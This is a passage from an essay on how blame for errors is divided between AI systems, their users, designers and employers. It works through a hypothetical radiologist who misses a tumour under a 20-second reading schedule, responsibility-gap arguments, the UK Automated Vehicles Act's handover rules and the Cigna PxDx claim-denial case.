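*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for finding faults in AI agents by redoing each step of a failed task many times, along with everything that follows it. An early, irrelevant step can appear to matter, because repeating it also repeats the later step that decided the outcome. The paper therefore proposes picking the latest step at which a new decision still changes the chance of failure. This rule is sensible for repairing software, but it would be unfair for blaming people, because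 the latest step in the clinic is nearly always the radiologist's signature, however bad the AI's answer or the schedule that came before it. The method also offers Shapley values for failures that two steps cause only in combination.

### Sorting errors by what a human would have done

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a way to assign responsibility for individual errors when an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. Here, a "flagged" scan is one the AI passed to a human for a decision, not one it marked as suspicious.

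For each error, they ask whether the human would have made it without the AI. If so, they call it inevitable, and if not, avoidable. They divide the inevitable errors by whether the AI flagged the case. Their rules are as follows, with the number of errors of each kind in their study of chest X-rays.

| Kind of error | Who answers for it | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | The human who decided | 2 |
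| Inevitable, unflagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 73 |

Qi and colleagues say in their conclusion that they divide the avoidable errors by flagging, but in their definitions and counts they divide the inevitable ones.

The study used 5,863 X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. Qi and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct with the proportion of pneumonia cases found. The score fell from 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone to 0.831 for the two together. They treat this fall as the blame for introducing the combined system, before allowing for the time it saves.

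Under their rules, the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. This result depends on the two neural networks used and the confidence thresholds the researchers set. A real doctor would make different errors, and a more cautious AI would flag more cases, which would shift responsibility for some errors from the designer to the doctor.

More than half of the errors are inevitable and unflagged, so asking the stand-in doctor would not have changed the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it seems strange to hold anyone responsible for failing to ask in these cases, but argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether a human could help. That is a good reason to criticise the design, but a poor one to hold the designer responsible for those 83 errors, since a better design would have led to the same diagnoses.

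The rule for flagged, inevitable errors has a different problem. Suppose the AI passes a scan to the radiologist, she spends the full 60 seconds on it, and the tumour is so faint that no radiologist could have seen it. She should answer for the result by explaining it to the patient, as her job requires, but it is hard to see why she should be blamed. Nothing she could have done would have made the miss less likely, so she scores 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which Qi and colleagues took as their starting point. They justify the rule by saying that human ability limits what the system can do, which explains why the error happened but doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

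The rule works better for a careless radiologist. If she would have missed an obvious tumour with or without the AI, her error is also "inevitable" by this definition, and she does deserve blame for it. But the definition can't distinguish her from the careful radiologist, because it compares each user only with herself. Comparing her with a competent radiologist who had a reasonable amount of time would distinguish them. The comparison has to include time because if she would miss a tumour in 20 seconds but find it in 60, her error is inevitable only under the clinic's schedule.

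The rules also don't cover one kind of error. The AI might pass on a scan and suggest that it is probably clear, and the radiologist, who would have found the tumour alone, might accept the suggestion. Her error is avoidable, so the AI and the designer should answer for it. But that rule was justified because the AI ought to have asked for human help, and here it did.

### When contributions can't be separated

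All these methods depend on knowing what each party would have done if another had acted differently. Some researchers think no satisfactory division is possible where people and AI systems keep influencing each other. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Nobody should be responsible for an outcome they didn't help cause, or beyond what they could foresee. At least one party must bear a substantial share, and the shares must cover all of the responsibility. They prove that, within their mathematical model, no division meets all four conditions once the AI systems are autonomous enough and a loop of influence includes both humans and machines. More oversight or better records wouldn't help unless the systems also became less autonomous.

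The last condition is the easiest to give up. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it by arguing that unassigned responsibility leaves a gap in governance, but Mu and Najib leave 0.12 of the responsibility for the crash unassigned, and this doesn't seem to create a gap. An insurer can still pay for harm that nobody deserves blame for. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions on 3,000 synthetic groups, which supports the mathematics but can't show that real clinics fit the model.

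In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a short workshop position paper, Ye (2026) describes a more practical difficulty called "contribution dissolution", in which the finished work no longer shows who contributed what. An AI system can shape a person's aims, the options they consider and the standards they apply, as well as the final answer. For example, someone may write every sentence of a report whose central idea came from a machine.

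The same thing could happen to the radiologist. Suppose she has worked with the AI for two years and has learned to look first at the places it tends to mark. It doesn't mark the tumour, and neither does she. If the AI had been switched off for that scan, she might still have looked in the same places and missed the tumour. Under the but-for test, the AI's answer would then have played no part in the miss, although two years of its answers had shaped how she looked. To measure that influence, we would need to know how she would read scans if she had never used the AI. Comparing her with similar radiologists who hadn't used it could give a rough average, but it couldn't show what she herself would have seen.

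Ye suggests worrying less about tracing contributions and deciding in advance which judgments a person must own. In academic peer review, for example, a reviewer may use a criticism that an AI wrote, provided she has assessed it, agrees with it and can defend it. It becomes a problem if she submits an objection she can't explain. Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which someone must be able to give the reasons for a decision, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it.

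This settles role responsibility, meaning whose job it is to answer, even when nobody can work out the causal shares. It can't establish that the person had enough control to deserve blame, and Ye recognises that responsibility can fall on the nearest human even if she had little control. A signature would meet the requirement only if the radiologist could say what she saw on the scan and why she thought it was clear. If she can say only that the AI had cleared it and the next scan was due, nobody has made the judgment, even though her name is on the report.

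## When a user of AI can be blamed: control and knowledge

The radiologist signed the report, so it is her job to answer for it. Whether she also deserves blame depends on two conditions that go back to Aristotle, control and knowledge. According to Porter and colleagues, someone who acted under duress may lack control, and someone who could not reasonably have foreseen the consequences does not meet the knowledge condition.

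### Applying the conditions to the radiologist

The software let her mark the scan as suspicious in about a second, so she had control if control means only the ability to override an answer. But she could have overridden every other answer that afternoon just as easily, and sending every patient for further tests would have been bad medicine. She needed to be able to override only the wrong answers, and for that she had to look at the scans properly. The schedule took away much of this ability, but she could still have spent a full minute on one scan that bothered her.

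She didn't know that the AI was wrong about this patient. But suppose she knew that each answer she accepted immediately had a 10% chance of being wrong. At 180 scans an hour, she would make about 18 errors, and if the errors are independent, her chance of getting through the hour without one would be about six in a billion. She would therefore have reason to expect that some of her reports were wrong, even if she was surprised that this one was.

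People can also be to blame for their own ignorance. Suppose the developer had emailed every clinic to warn that the AI often misses tumours behind the collarbone, where this one was. If the radiologist deleted the email unread, her ignorance is a poor excuse. If a manager kept the warning from the staff because it would slow them down, the radiologist's ignorance does excuse her, and the manager is to blame for it.

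A doctor doesn't need to know how a diagnostic AI works to be blamed for a decision she makes with it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a doctor can't see how a deep-learning system tells a positive case from a negative one, and that even its designers largely can't. This would stop her from explaining the AI's answer to the patient, but it wouldn't stop her from seeing a tumour herself.

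*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) requires more of anyone whose job is to take responsibility for an AI's decisions. They must know the system well enough, have time for a proper review, and be able to understand the proposed decision and weigh the moral and legal considerations. Buddeberg doubts that organisations can often find such people. The requirement to understand the AI's decision seems too strict for radiologists, who can read scans without AI. It makes more sense for someone with no evidence of her own, such as a bank clerk who has to approve a credit score she can't work out herself.

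### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines, nobody meets the conditions for blame. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals tell the operator what they will do. By using the machine as directed, she accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a NASA technician steers a rover into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, Matthias thinks no one is to blame and society should bear the cost.

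His argument about learning machines has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control.
3. So these machines will do some harm for which we can't justly blame anyone.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

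Most of his paper defends the second premise. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its programmer can only test it. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, which they can't do without making errors. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive on the 34th floor wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Even if the manufacturer can prove that the lift's performance will approach the best possible, it couldn't have predicted that wait.

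The argument fits the lift better than it fits a scan reader that the developer trained once and then left unchanged, because the developer can test the exact version that the clinic will use.

### Is deploying an unpredictable system a choice?

The argument works only if blame requires control over the particular harm, and that requirement is too strict. A man who throws bricks off a roof without looking can't predict where they will land or who will be below. We still blame him if one hits somebody, because he knew that might happen and could have chosen not to throw them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that we can likewise blame a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians, or a manager who puts an unpredictable car on public roads. Johannes Himmelreich has defended a similar view of commanders and autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio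 and Mecacci think the point is more controversial for developers, who have less power over such decisions.

Matthias anticipated this objection. He grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but says that this is different from being responsible for the executive's wait. He also argues that knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best doesn't answer the question of responsibility, because it doesn't rule out errors.

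He is right that some harms will remain. If using the lift was reasonable and everyone knew the risks, there may be nobody to blame for the missed meeting, but then it was an ordinary accident, like the loss of the rover. Statistics do matter, because they help to show whether taking the risk was reasonable. A clinic that knows how many extra errors quick acceptance causes can judge whether the time saved is worth the risk, even though it can't predict which patients those errors will affect.

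### Do learning systems remove control?

Matthias's own medical example counts against the second premise. In it, a system diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They couldn't predict which healthy people would get false alarms, but they chose which kind of mistake the system would make more often. If they had made the opposite choice to save money on follow-up tests, we would know whom to blame for the missed cancers.

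The problem has sources besides learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies already had the problem of many hands. They think AI makes it worse by adding more people to the chain and making the system's behaviour harder to explain.

A defender of the argument can reply that choosing an error rate is very different from supervising each case. Matthias says that supervision is often impossible because the machine has more information than its operator or acts too fast. Asking an expert to verify each diagnosis would also defeat the purpose of a machine designed for places without experts. This is a good reply for the rural hospital, but it doesn't help the radiologist's clinic, which has an expert and chose to give her 20 seconds.

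### Is a gap rare, or harmless?

Kiener (2025) denies that AI creates a responsibility gap and argues that it leads to "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. Suppose the radiologist hurried, the manager set an unsafe schedule, the developer advertised an error rate measured on unusually easy scans, and the clinic's buyer never asked about it. The patient could blame all four, but each could point to the other three. If all four had taken proper care, it would be harder to see why any of them deserved blame, although they might still owe her an explanation. Tigard (2020) also denies that AI creates a gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*.

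Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't find them very troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person, and failed as rarely as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but the standards for AI are still in dispute. They also don't want to leave it to engineers to decide what is good enough. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from this, partly because professional opinion can favour the profession.

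Peter Königs also thinks that we needn't worry much about responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some of them, because some choices are so painful that it may be better to spare people the responsibility for making them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, disagrees with Königs, arguing that autonomous robots decide as human adults do but can't suffer for their bad decisions, and that most people would want to avoid this combination.

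The practical worries are that people who can escape blame will take less care, that victims may go without compensation, and that their anger will have no proper target. Insurance can address only the second. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) links the dispute to an older disagreement about how much feelings such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. If resentment is an important response to being wronged, a responsibility gap looks like a real loss. But if everybody took proper care, the patient was unlucky rather than wronged, and her resentment would be mistaken.

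### Gaps in other kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, a gap in *culpability*, which is close to blameworthiness. The other three can remain even when it is clear who is to blame.

*Moral accountability* is the ability to explain one's actions to others. The radiologist may admit that she was careless and still be unable to tell the patient why the AI marked the scan as clear. *Public accountability* is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. If a public hospital buys its AI from a company that keeps the workings secret, neither the doctors nor the health minister may be able to explain a pattern of missed cancers. *Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm. A manager at an IT company may fail in this duty because she sincerely believes that she is helping the public by making people's lives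 more comfortable, and that reducing her products' bad effects isn't her job.

More explainable AI would help with some of this, but a complicated system might be explainable only to a few specialists, and only months after an accident. Such an explanation could satisfy an inquiry without helping the radiologist catch the error.

Buddeberg extends the forward-looking duty, arguing that people share a responsibility to keep asking whether the development and use of AI are just and whether the rules governing it are good enough. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that if we think only about individual liability, people can excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, their employer's orders or their own powerlessness. The radiologist could plead all three. This shared responsibility would give her and her colleagues a reason to challenge the schedule, but it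 can't settle how much blame she deserves for this tumour.

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish has the opposite worry to Matthias's. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues explain that this can happen because the person's failure to step in is the most visible part of what happened, and because it was their job to be the last safeguard. Porter and colleagues add that the nearest person is also often the easiest to sue.

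In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver on board, who could have stopped the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The company faced no charges, even though federal investigators had documented engineering failures and a poor safety culture. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, so a person who serves as a crumple zone may deserve part of the blame but get nearly all of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also hold the company responsible for testing features on public roads before they were safe, and the Arizona authorities responsible for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

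The missed tumour could illustrate either worry. Someone persuaded by Matthias might say that nobody is to blame, because nobody could have predicted the AI's answer on this scan and the radiologist had no time to check it. Someone persuaded by Elish might expect the clinic to discipline the radiologist and leave the schedule unchanged. Both could be right, because Matthias is concerned with who deserves blame and Elish with who gets it. A gap may even help create a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that when people can't find anyone who deserves blame, they may look for a scapegoat.

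If the manager knew the error rates and set the schedule anyway, though, there is no responsibility gap, and saying that there is one would excuse the manager while the radiologist takes the blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second term would suit a clinic in which the manager sets the pace and the radiologist signs the reports.

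### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the standard is meant to prevent both scapegoating and the failure to hold anyone to account for avoidable accidents. It applies to the people, machines and organisation taken together, and it has two conditions.

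*Tracking* requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. A faint shadow on a scan is a reason to look longer, so the clinic doesn't meet this condition if it gives every scan 20 seconds.

*Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it understands what the system can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. Suppose the developer knows the error rates but not the schedule, the manager can change the schedule but has never asked about the error rates, and the radiologist knows about both but can't change either. No single person then has the necessary knowledge and power. The clinic could fix this by giving the manager the error rates and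 making clear that she must answer for the results. It would then be fair to blame her if she kept the 20 seconds, although patients would be no safer.

Having a person watch or approve everything is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car could meet this standard without supervision if it had its own lane, readable signs and fairly predictable traffic. The radiologist's clinic doesn't meet the standard, even though she signs every report.

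It is hard to decide whose reasons are relevant. The Uber car responded quite well to the company's wish to test its technology quickly. Saying that it should have responded to the safety of pedestrians instead requires a moral judgment that the tracking condition doesn't supply. The standard is more useful for designing a workplace than for dividing blame after an accident.

### Can the AI hold a share of the responsibility?

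Matthias assumes, with little discussion, that a machine cannot deserve blame. His conclusion depends on this assumption because he attributes some errors to the machine itself. If the machine could also deserve blame for them, there would be no responsibility gap.

Most philosophers treat AI systems as tools in this respect. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a person could answer for the computer's decisions, but the premise is still the majority view. Buddeberg gives the usual reasons for it: AI systems lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about thoughts).

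The best argument for treating an AI as a responsible agent is a comparison with companies. A company has no feelings or body, but we often blame companies. If an AI system can pursue goals, respond to criticism and change its behaviour, it may seem arbitrary not to hold it responsible too. Tigard is sympathetic to this approach and regards moral responsibility as a practice flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. Porter and colleagues accept that companies can be morally responsible, but only because companies consist of people who can choose what to do. An AI system has no such members, so the comparison fails unless the system itself can choose, which is disputed.

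Even if a future AI deserved blame, that alone wouldn't reduce the clinic's blame. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring responsibility to AI can help people and companies avoid their own.

A person might also take responsibility voluntarily. In a 2022 article, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asked whether people could close them by choice. He proposed that someone can sometimes make herself answerable for harm an AI has already caused. A father whose small child has broken a neighbour's window may do something similar when he goes next door to explain and apologise, although he did nothing wrong. In the clinic, the director could tell the patient that she, as director, now takes responsibility for explaining the mistake and putting it right.

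This would give the patient somebody to talk to, which is a large part of what she lacks when there is a gap. It wouldn't make the director blameworthy, because nobody comes to deserve blame just by announcing it. The offer also has to be voluntary, and it should come from someone with the power to change things. If the manager pressed a junior radiologist into taking responsibility for the miss, he would only be making her a crumple zone, even if she agreed to it.

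## How time to deliberate changes what the user answers for

A director who offers to answer for the missed tumour leaves open how much of it the radiologist should answer for. Her best defence is that she had 20 seconds. It draws on a principle that Hart applied to criminal punishment, that people should have both the capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use that capacity. Applied to blame and time, the argument runs:

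1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. If avoiding the harm takes judgement, a fair opportunity includes enough time to judge.
3. A user who had too little time, through no fault of her own, lacked that opportunity.
4. So she deserves less blame than a user who had enough time, and none if nobody could have done better in the time she had.

Lack of time limits the radiologist's control and also affects what we can expect her to know. If she had less than a minute, it would be odd to say that she should have known about a tumour that a competent colleague would have needed a minute to find.

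Step 2 is too strong if "judge" means conscious reflection. A driver has no time to reflect when a child runs into the road, but we blame him for not braking if he was looking at his phone, because an attentive driver would have braked by reflex. Similarly, an experienced radiologist may recognise a large tumour in two or three seconds, so having only 20 seconds is a poor excuse for missing one. Responsibility depends on whether a competent person could have got the case right in the time available.

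Lack of time also excuses the radiologist only for what it prevented her from doing. Typing "AI result, not checked" on a report takes a few seconds and would warn the patient's own doctor. If she signs as though she had read the scan properly, she can be criticized for that, however fast the clinic makes her work.

### The radiologist's 20 seconds

Suppose the clinic's software moves to the next scan after 20 seconds, whatever she does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula compares what she did only with alternatives she had. A 60-second check isn't one of them, so she scores zero for not doing it. She may still get a positive score for not using the 20 seconds. If a quick look would have cut the chance of error from 10% to 8%, she scores 0.02 for accepting the answer at once.

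The act to assess is then the clinic's choice of schedule. The clinic could have used 60-second slots instead, which would have cut the risk of error by 0.06 per scan, before any discount for cost. The schedule covers every scan, so the difference over an hour's 180 scans is about 11 errors.

To read the same number of scans with full checks, the clinic would need three radiologists instead of one. If it could easily afford the other two, most of its 0.06 blame remains. But if it is the only clinic within a hundred miles and can't recruit anyone, longer slots would leave 120 scans an hour unread, which might harm more patients than hurried reading does. The clinic's blame would then be low too, so excusing the radiologist doesn't always mean that someone else deserves the blame.

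More realistically, the software lets her overrun and the clinic makes her pay for it, perhaps with a reprimand or a lost bonus. Suppose this costs her 50 on a scale where the formula's N is 100. The discount halves her score:

0.06 × (100 − 50) / 100 = 0.03

If the clinic punished overruns so harshly that the cost rose to 90, her score would fall to 0.006. The harsher punishment would make her less blameworthy, but it is the clinic's own act and counts against the clinic. The 50 is invented, and people would argue about it in a real case. A reprimand does far more harm to a trainee on a temporary visa than to a senior partner.

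If the clinic counts only the hourly total, she can spend more than 20 seconds on some scans and less on others. If accepting an answer takes one second, she can fully check 57 of the 180 scans and accept the other 123. Even if she picks the 57 at random, the expected number of errors falls from 18 to about 14.6, and she should do better by picking the scans that look odd. She would then answer for how she divided the hour. It would be hard to excuse her if she had fully checked easy scans and accepted one with a visible shadow without checking it.

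### Emergencies

Sometimes nobody chose how little time there is to decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions about badly injured children, who may need a blood transfusion or brain surgery at once and can die if clinicians wait for certainty. In the experiment, 35 clinicians from six health systems judged 12 simulated cases under time pressure. They were more likely to decide correctly when a simulated AI summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong.

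A trauma doctor who follows such advice and turns out to be wrong may well have made the best decision open to her. She could have waited for a better-informed recommendation, but Mastrianni and colleagues point out that waiting in an emergency gives up time to gain accuracy. They also warn that ways of working with AI that suit radiology may not suit emergency medicine, where doctors have much less time to engage with the system's output.

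The hospital can still be to blame for how it prepared. It knows injured children will arrive, even if not when, so it can decide beforehand who will lead the team and when they should use the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues want clear policies on responsibility and liability before hospitals adopt these tools. An employer may also describe ordinary understaffing as an emergency. A flood of patients after a train crash is an emergency, but a clinic that is overwhelmed every Tuesday afternoon has too few radiologists working then.

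### Cars that hand back control

An interface can also determine how long the user has to decide. If an AI files its report after 20 seconds unless the radiologist vetoes it, a designer or manager chose that time limit. Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then prompt a person to take over.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to set rules for these handovers. Part 1, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles*, calls the car's request a "transition demand" and the time the person has to respond a "transition period". As far as is reasonably practicable, the period must be long enough for her to prepare to take control and then take it, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission for England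 and Wales, whose joint report led to the Act, had required that the person have enough time to become aware of the situation.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, ties the person's liability to that period. She is the "user-in-charge" while she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it, and she is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. If the car was already heading for a cyclist when she took the wheel, she is still immune unless her driving after that fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. But she loses the immunity once the car has signalled her to take over and the transition period has ended, except where certain failures of the car caused the offence.

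Under the same principle, the radiologist would not be responsible for missing a tumour until she had had enough time to read the scan. The principle protects users only if the period is realistic. If the transition period were too short, the driver would have a formal duty to take over but no fair chance to do it, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

She must also prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that her time had not run out. Her proof could depend on a few seconds of the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant issues for insurers, and a driver facing prosecution would need that data at least as much.

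As of October 2026, the immunity doesn't protect anyone yet, because the government can't authorise a self-driving car under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect. It opened its consultation on the draft only in June. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the trade body techUK, Parliament must still approve the final statement, and a consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. Mondaq gives 2027 as the earliest date for wider deployment.

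Germany has had a comparable rule since 2017. Its Road Traffic Act requires the car to signal the need to take over with "sufficient reserve time", and it also doesn't specify the number of seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and came into force in 2021, does. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of its request before it begins a safe stop. Ten seconds is plenty of time to grip a steering wheel, but it may not be enough for someone who was watching a film to make sense of confusing roadworks.

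### An insurer's 1.2 seconds

When an employer sets the pace, the employee can usually slow down if she accepts the consequences, so it is harder to tell how much choice she had. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", flagged tests and treatments that didn't match an approved diagnosis. The doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

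Denying 300,000 claims takes doctors about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled. On this evidence, the pace was mainly the company's choice. How far that excuses the doctors depends on what they would have lost by opening the files, which the scorecards alone don't show.

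Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without any algorithms or AI. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the denials come after treatment and make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny them.

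Some of these points matter. If the codes are good, most of the denials may have been correct, and a claim for a cheap test justifies less of a doctor's time than one for a cancer scan. We also can't tell from the speed alone how many patients lost money they were owed. But whether the software counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds has not judged the patient's case either way.

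Patients who sued Cigna argued that their insurance policies promised them a decision by a medical director. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), agreed that such a promise isn't kept if an algorithm decides and a director only "pushes the button". California law also allows only a qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court said that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the algorithm.

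The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the patients' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. It dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the six patients because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, two named patients remained. They proposed to file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

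### When the user caused the hurry

The shortage of time may also be entirely the radiologist's own fault. Suppose another clinic gives her an hour to read 60 scans, and she spends the first 40 minutes on the phone to a friend. She then has 20 seconds a scan, the same as under the strict schedule. When the scan with the tumour comes up, she can't check it properly without neglecting the others, but she would have had more time if she had ended the call sooner.

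If someone lacked control when a harm happened, philosophers look for an earlier choice of hers that took the control away. They call this *tracing*. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to brake in time but could have decided not to drive. (The tracing condition for meaningful human control is a different idea.)

The earlier choice has to meet the conditions for blame too. The radiologist is not to blame for the lost 40 minutes if she spent them resuscitating a colleague. Nor is she much to blame if there were only 20 scans on her list when she picked up the phone, because she would still have had a minute for each and couldn't have foreseen that another 40 would arrive. She is more to blame if she accepted a second clinic's list for the extra fee, knowing she already had a full day's work.

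The clinic would be tracing the blame back too far if it argued that the radiologist chose the hurried pace by taking a job she knew had 20-second slots. If she had turned the job down, the clinic would probably have hired someone else to work at the same speed, and the patients would have been no safer. Taking the job did give her some reason to object to the schedule once she saw its effects, but the schedule was still the clinic's to change.

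Criminal law uses tracing as well. The UK Act creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. Guilt depends on what would have been obvious to a careful user when she switched on the self-driving feature, so someone who sets off with a visibly loose wheel can be guilty even though she wasn't driving when it came off. The user-in-charge's immunity doesn't cover her own condition either, so she could still be charged for being drunk.

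### Time available and thinking done

Having time to think is different from thinking. Four radiologists might each clear the same scan after the AI has missed a tumour on it, yet deserve very different amounts of blame.

Suppose one of them is on a quiet night shift with ten minutes until the next scan. She accepts the AI's answer in a second and goes back to her crossword. This is ordinary negligence. She could easily have checked the answer, so her 0.06 is barely reduced.

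Another radiologist has the strict 20-second schedule and also accepts the answer in a second. A log of their decisions would look the same, but this radiologist had no time for the full check. If she would have skipped it even with a free minute, her case resembles one imagined by the philosopher John Locke, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Philosophers still disagree about how far such a person is responsible for staying. The radiologist's indifference deserves criticism, but it is harder to blame her for this miss on the ground that she skipped the full check, because she couldn't have done it whether she cared or not.

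The radiologist in a third clinic has a full minute and uses it. She sees a faint shadow, takes it for an old scar, notes that the AI has cleared the scan, and signs. If most competent colleagues would have read it the same way, her mistake is one that can remain after a proper check, and she deserves no blame. If hardly any would have, her effort doesn't excuse her, though her fault is poor judgement rather than carelessness.

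The last radiologist works with a much better AI. On its own it errs on 2% of scans, and the clinic's records show that the rate rises to 3% when radiologists second-guess it. Douer and Meyer's students similarly did worse than the aid they were overruling. After studying the records, she decided to follow the AI without checking each scan. She had thought the policy through in advance, and it was sound. One missed tumour doesn't change that, because checking would have led to more missed tumours.

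Her defence holds only if the evidence covers the scan in front of her. If the records come from adults and this patient is a child, she needs a new reason to defer. She also has to be open about deferring. A patient who was promised a radiologist's own reading hasn't had one, even if the AI's reading was more reliable. The patients suing Cigna make a similar complaint about being promised a medical director's review. This policy wouldn't be sound at the original clinic, because full checks there reduce errors.

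The radiologist who thought for a minute seems more responsible for her report than the one with the crossword, because she weighed the evidence and made the decision her own. Yet she seems less to blame. Both can be true because she is responsible for a considered judgement, while her colleague is to blame for not making one. Buddeberg holds that responsibility includes an obligation to give reasons to the people one's actions affect. The first radiologist has reasons that the patient can question, and they may turn out to be good ones, but her colleague can only cite the AI's output.

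Deliberation counts in the radiologist's favour when it is a way of taking care, but it can also show that she knew what she was doing, which makes her more to blame. If she had used her minute to work out that the shadow was probably a tumour, and then cleared the scan to avoid a tedious follow-up, she would be far worse than careless.

So if the clinic extends its slots to 60 seconds, the radiologist will have more to answer for. When she misses a tumour, she will have to defend her reading of the scan instead of blaming the time limit. If she uses the extra time, she should also miss fewer tumours.

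## Experiments on time pressure and forced deliberation

Longer slots will reduce the radiologist's errors only if she uses the extra time to question the AI. Experiments disagree on whether people in a hurry follow AI advice more, including when it is wrong. Some find that they do, others find no effect, and in at least one, people with less time followed the advice less. The effect depends a good deal on whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own opinion.

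### Puzzles against the clock

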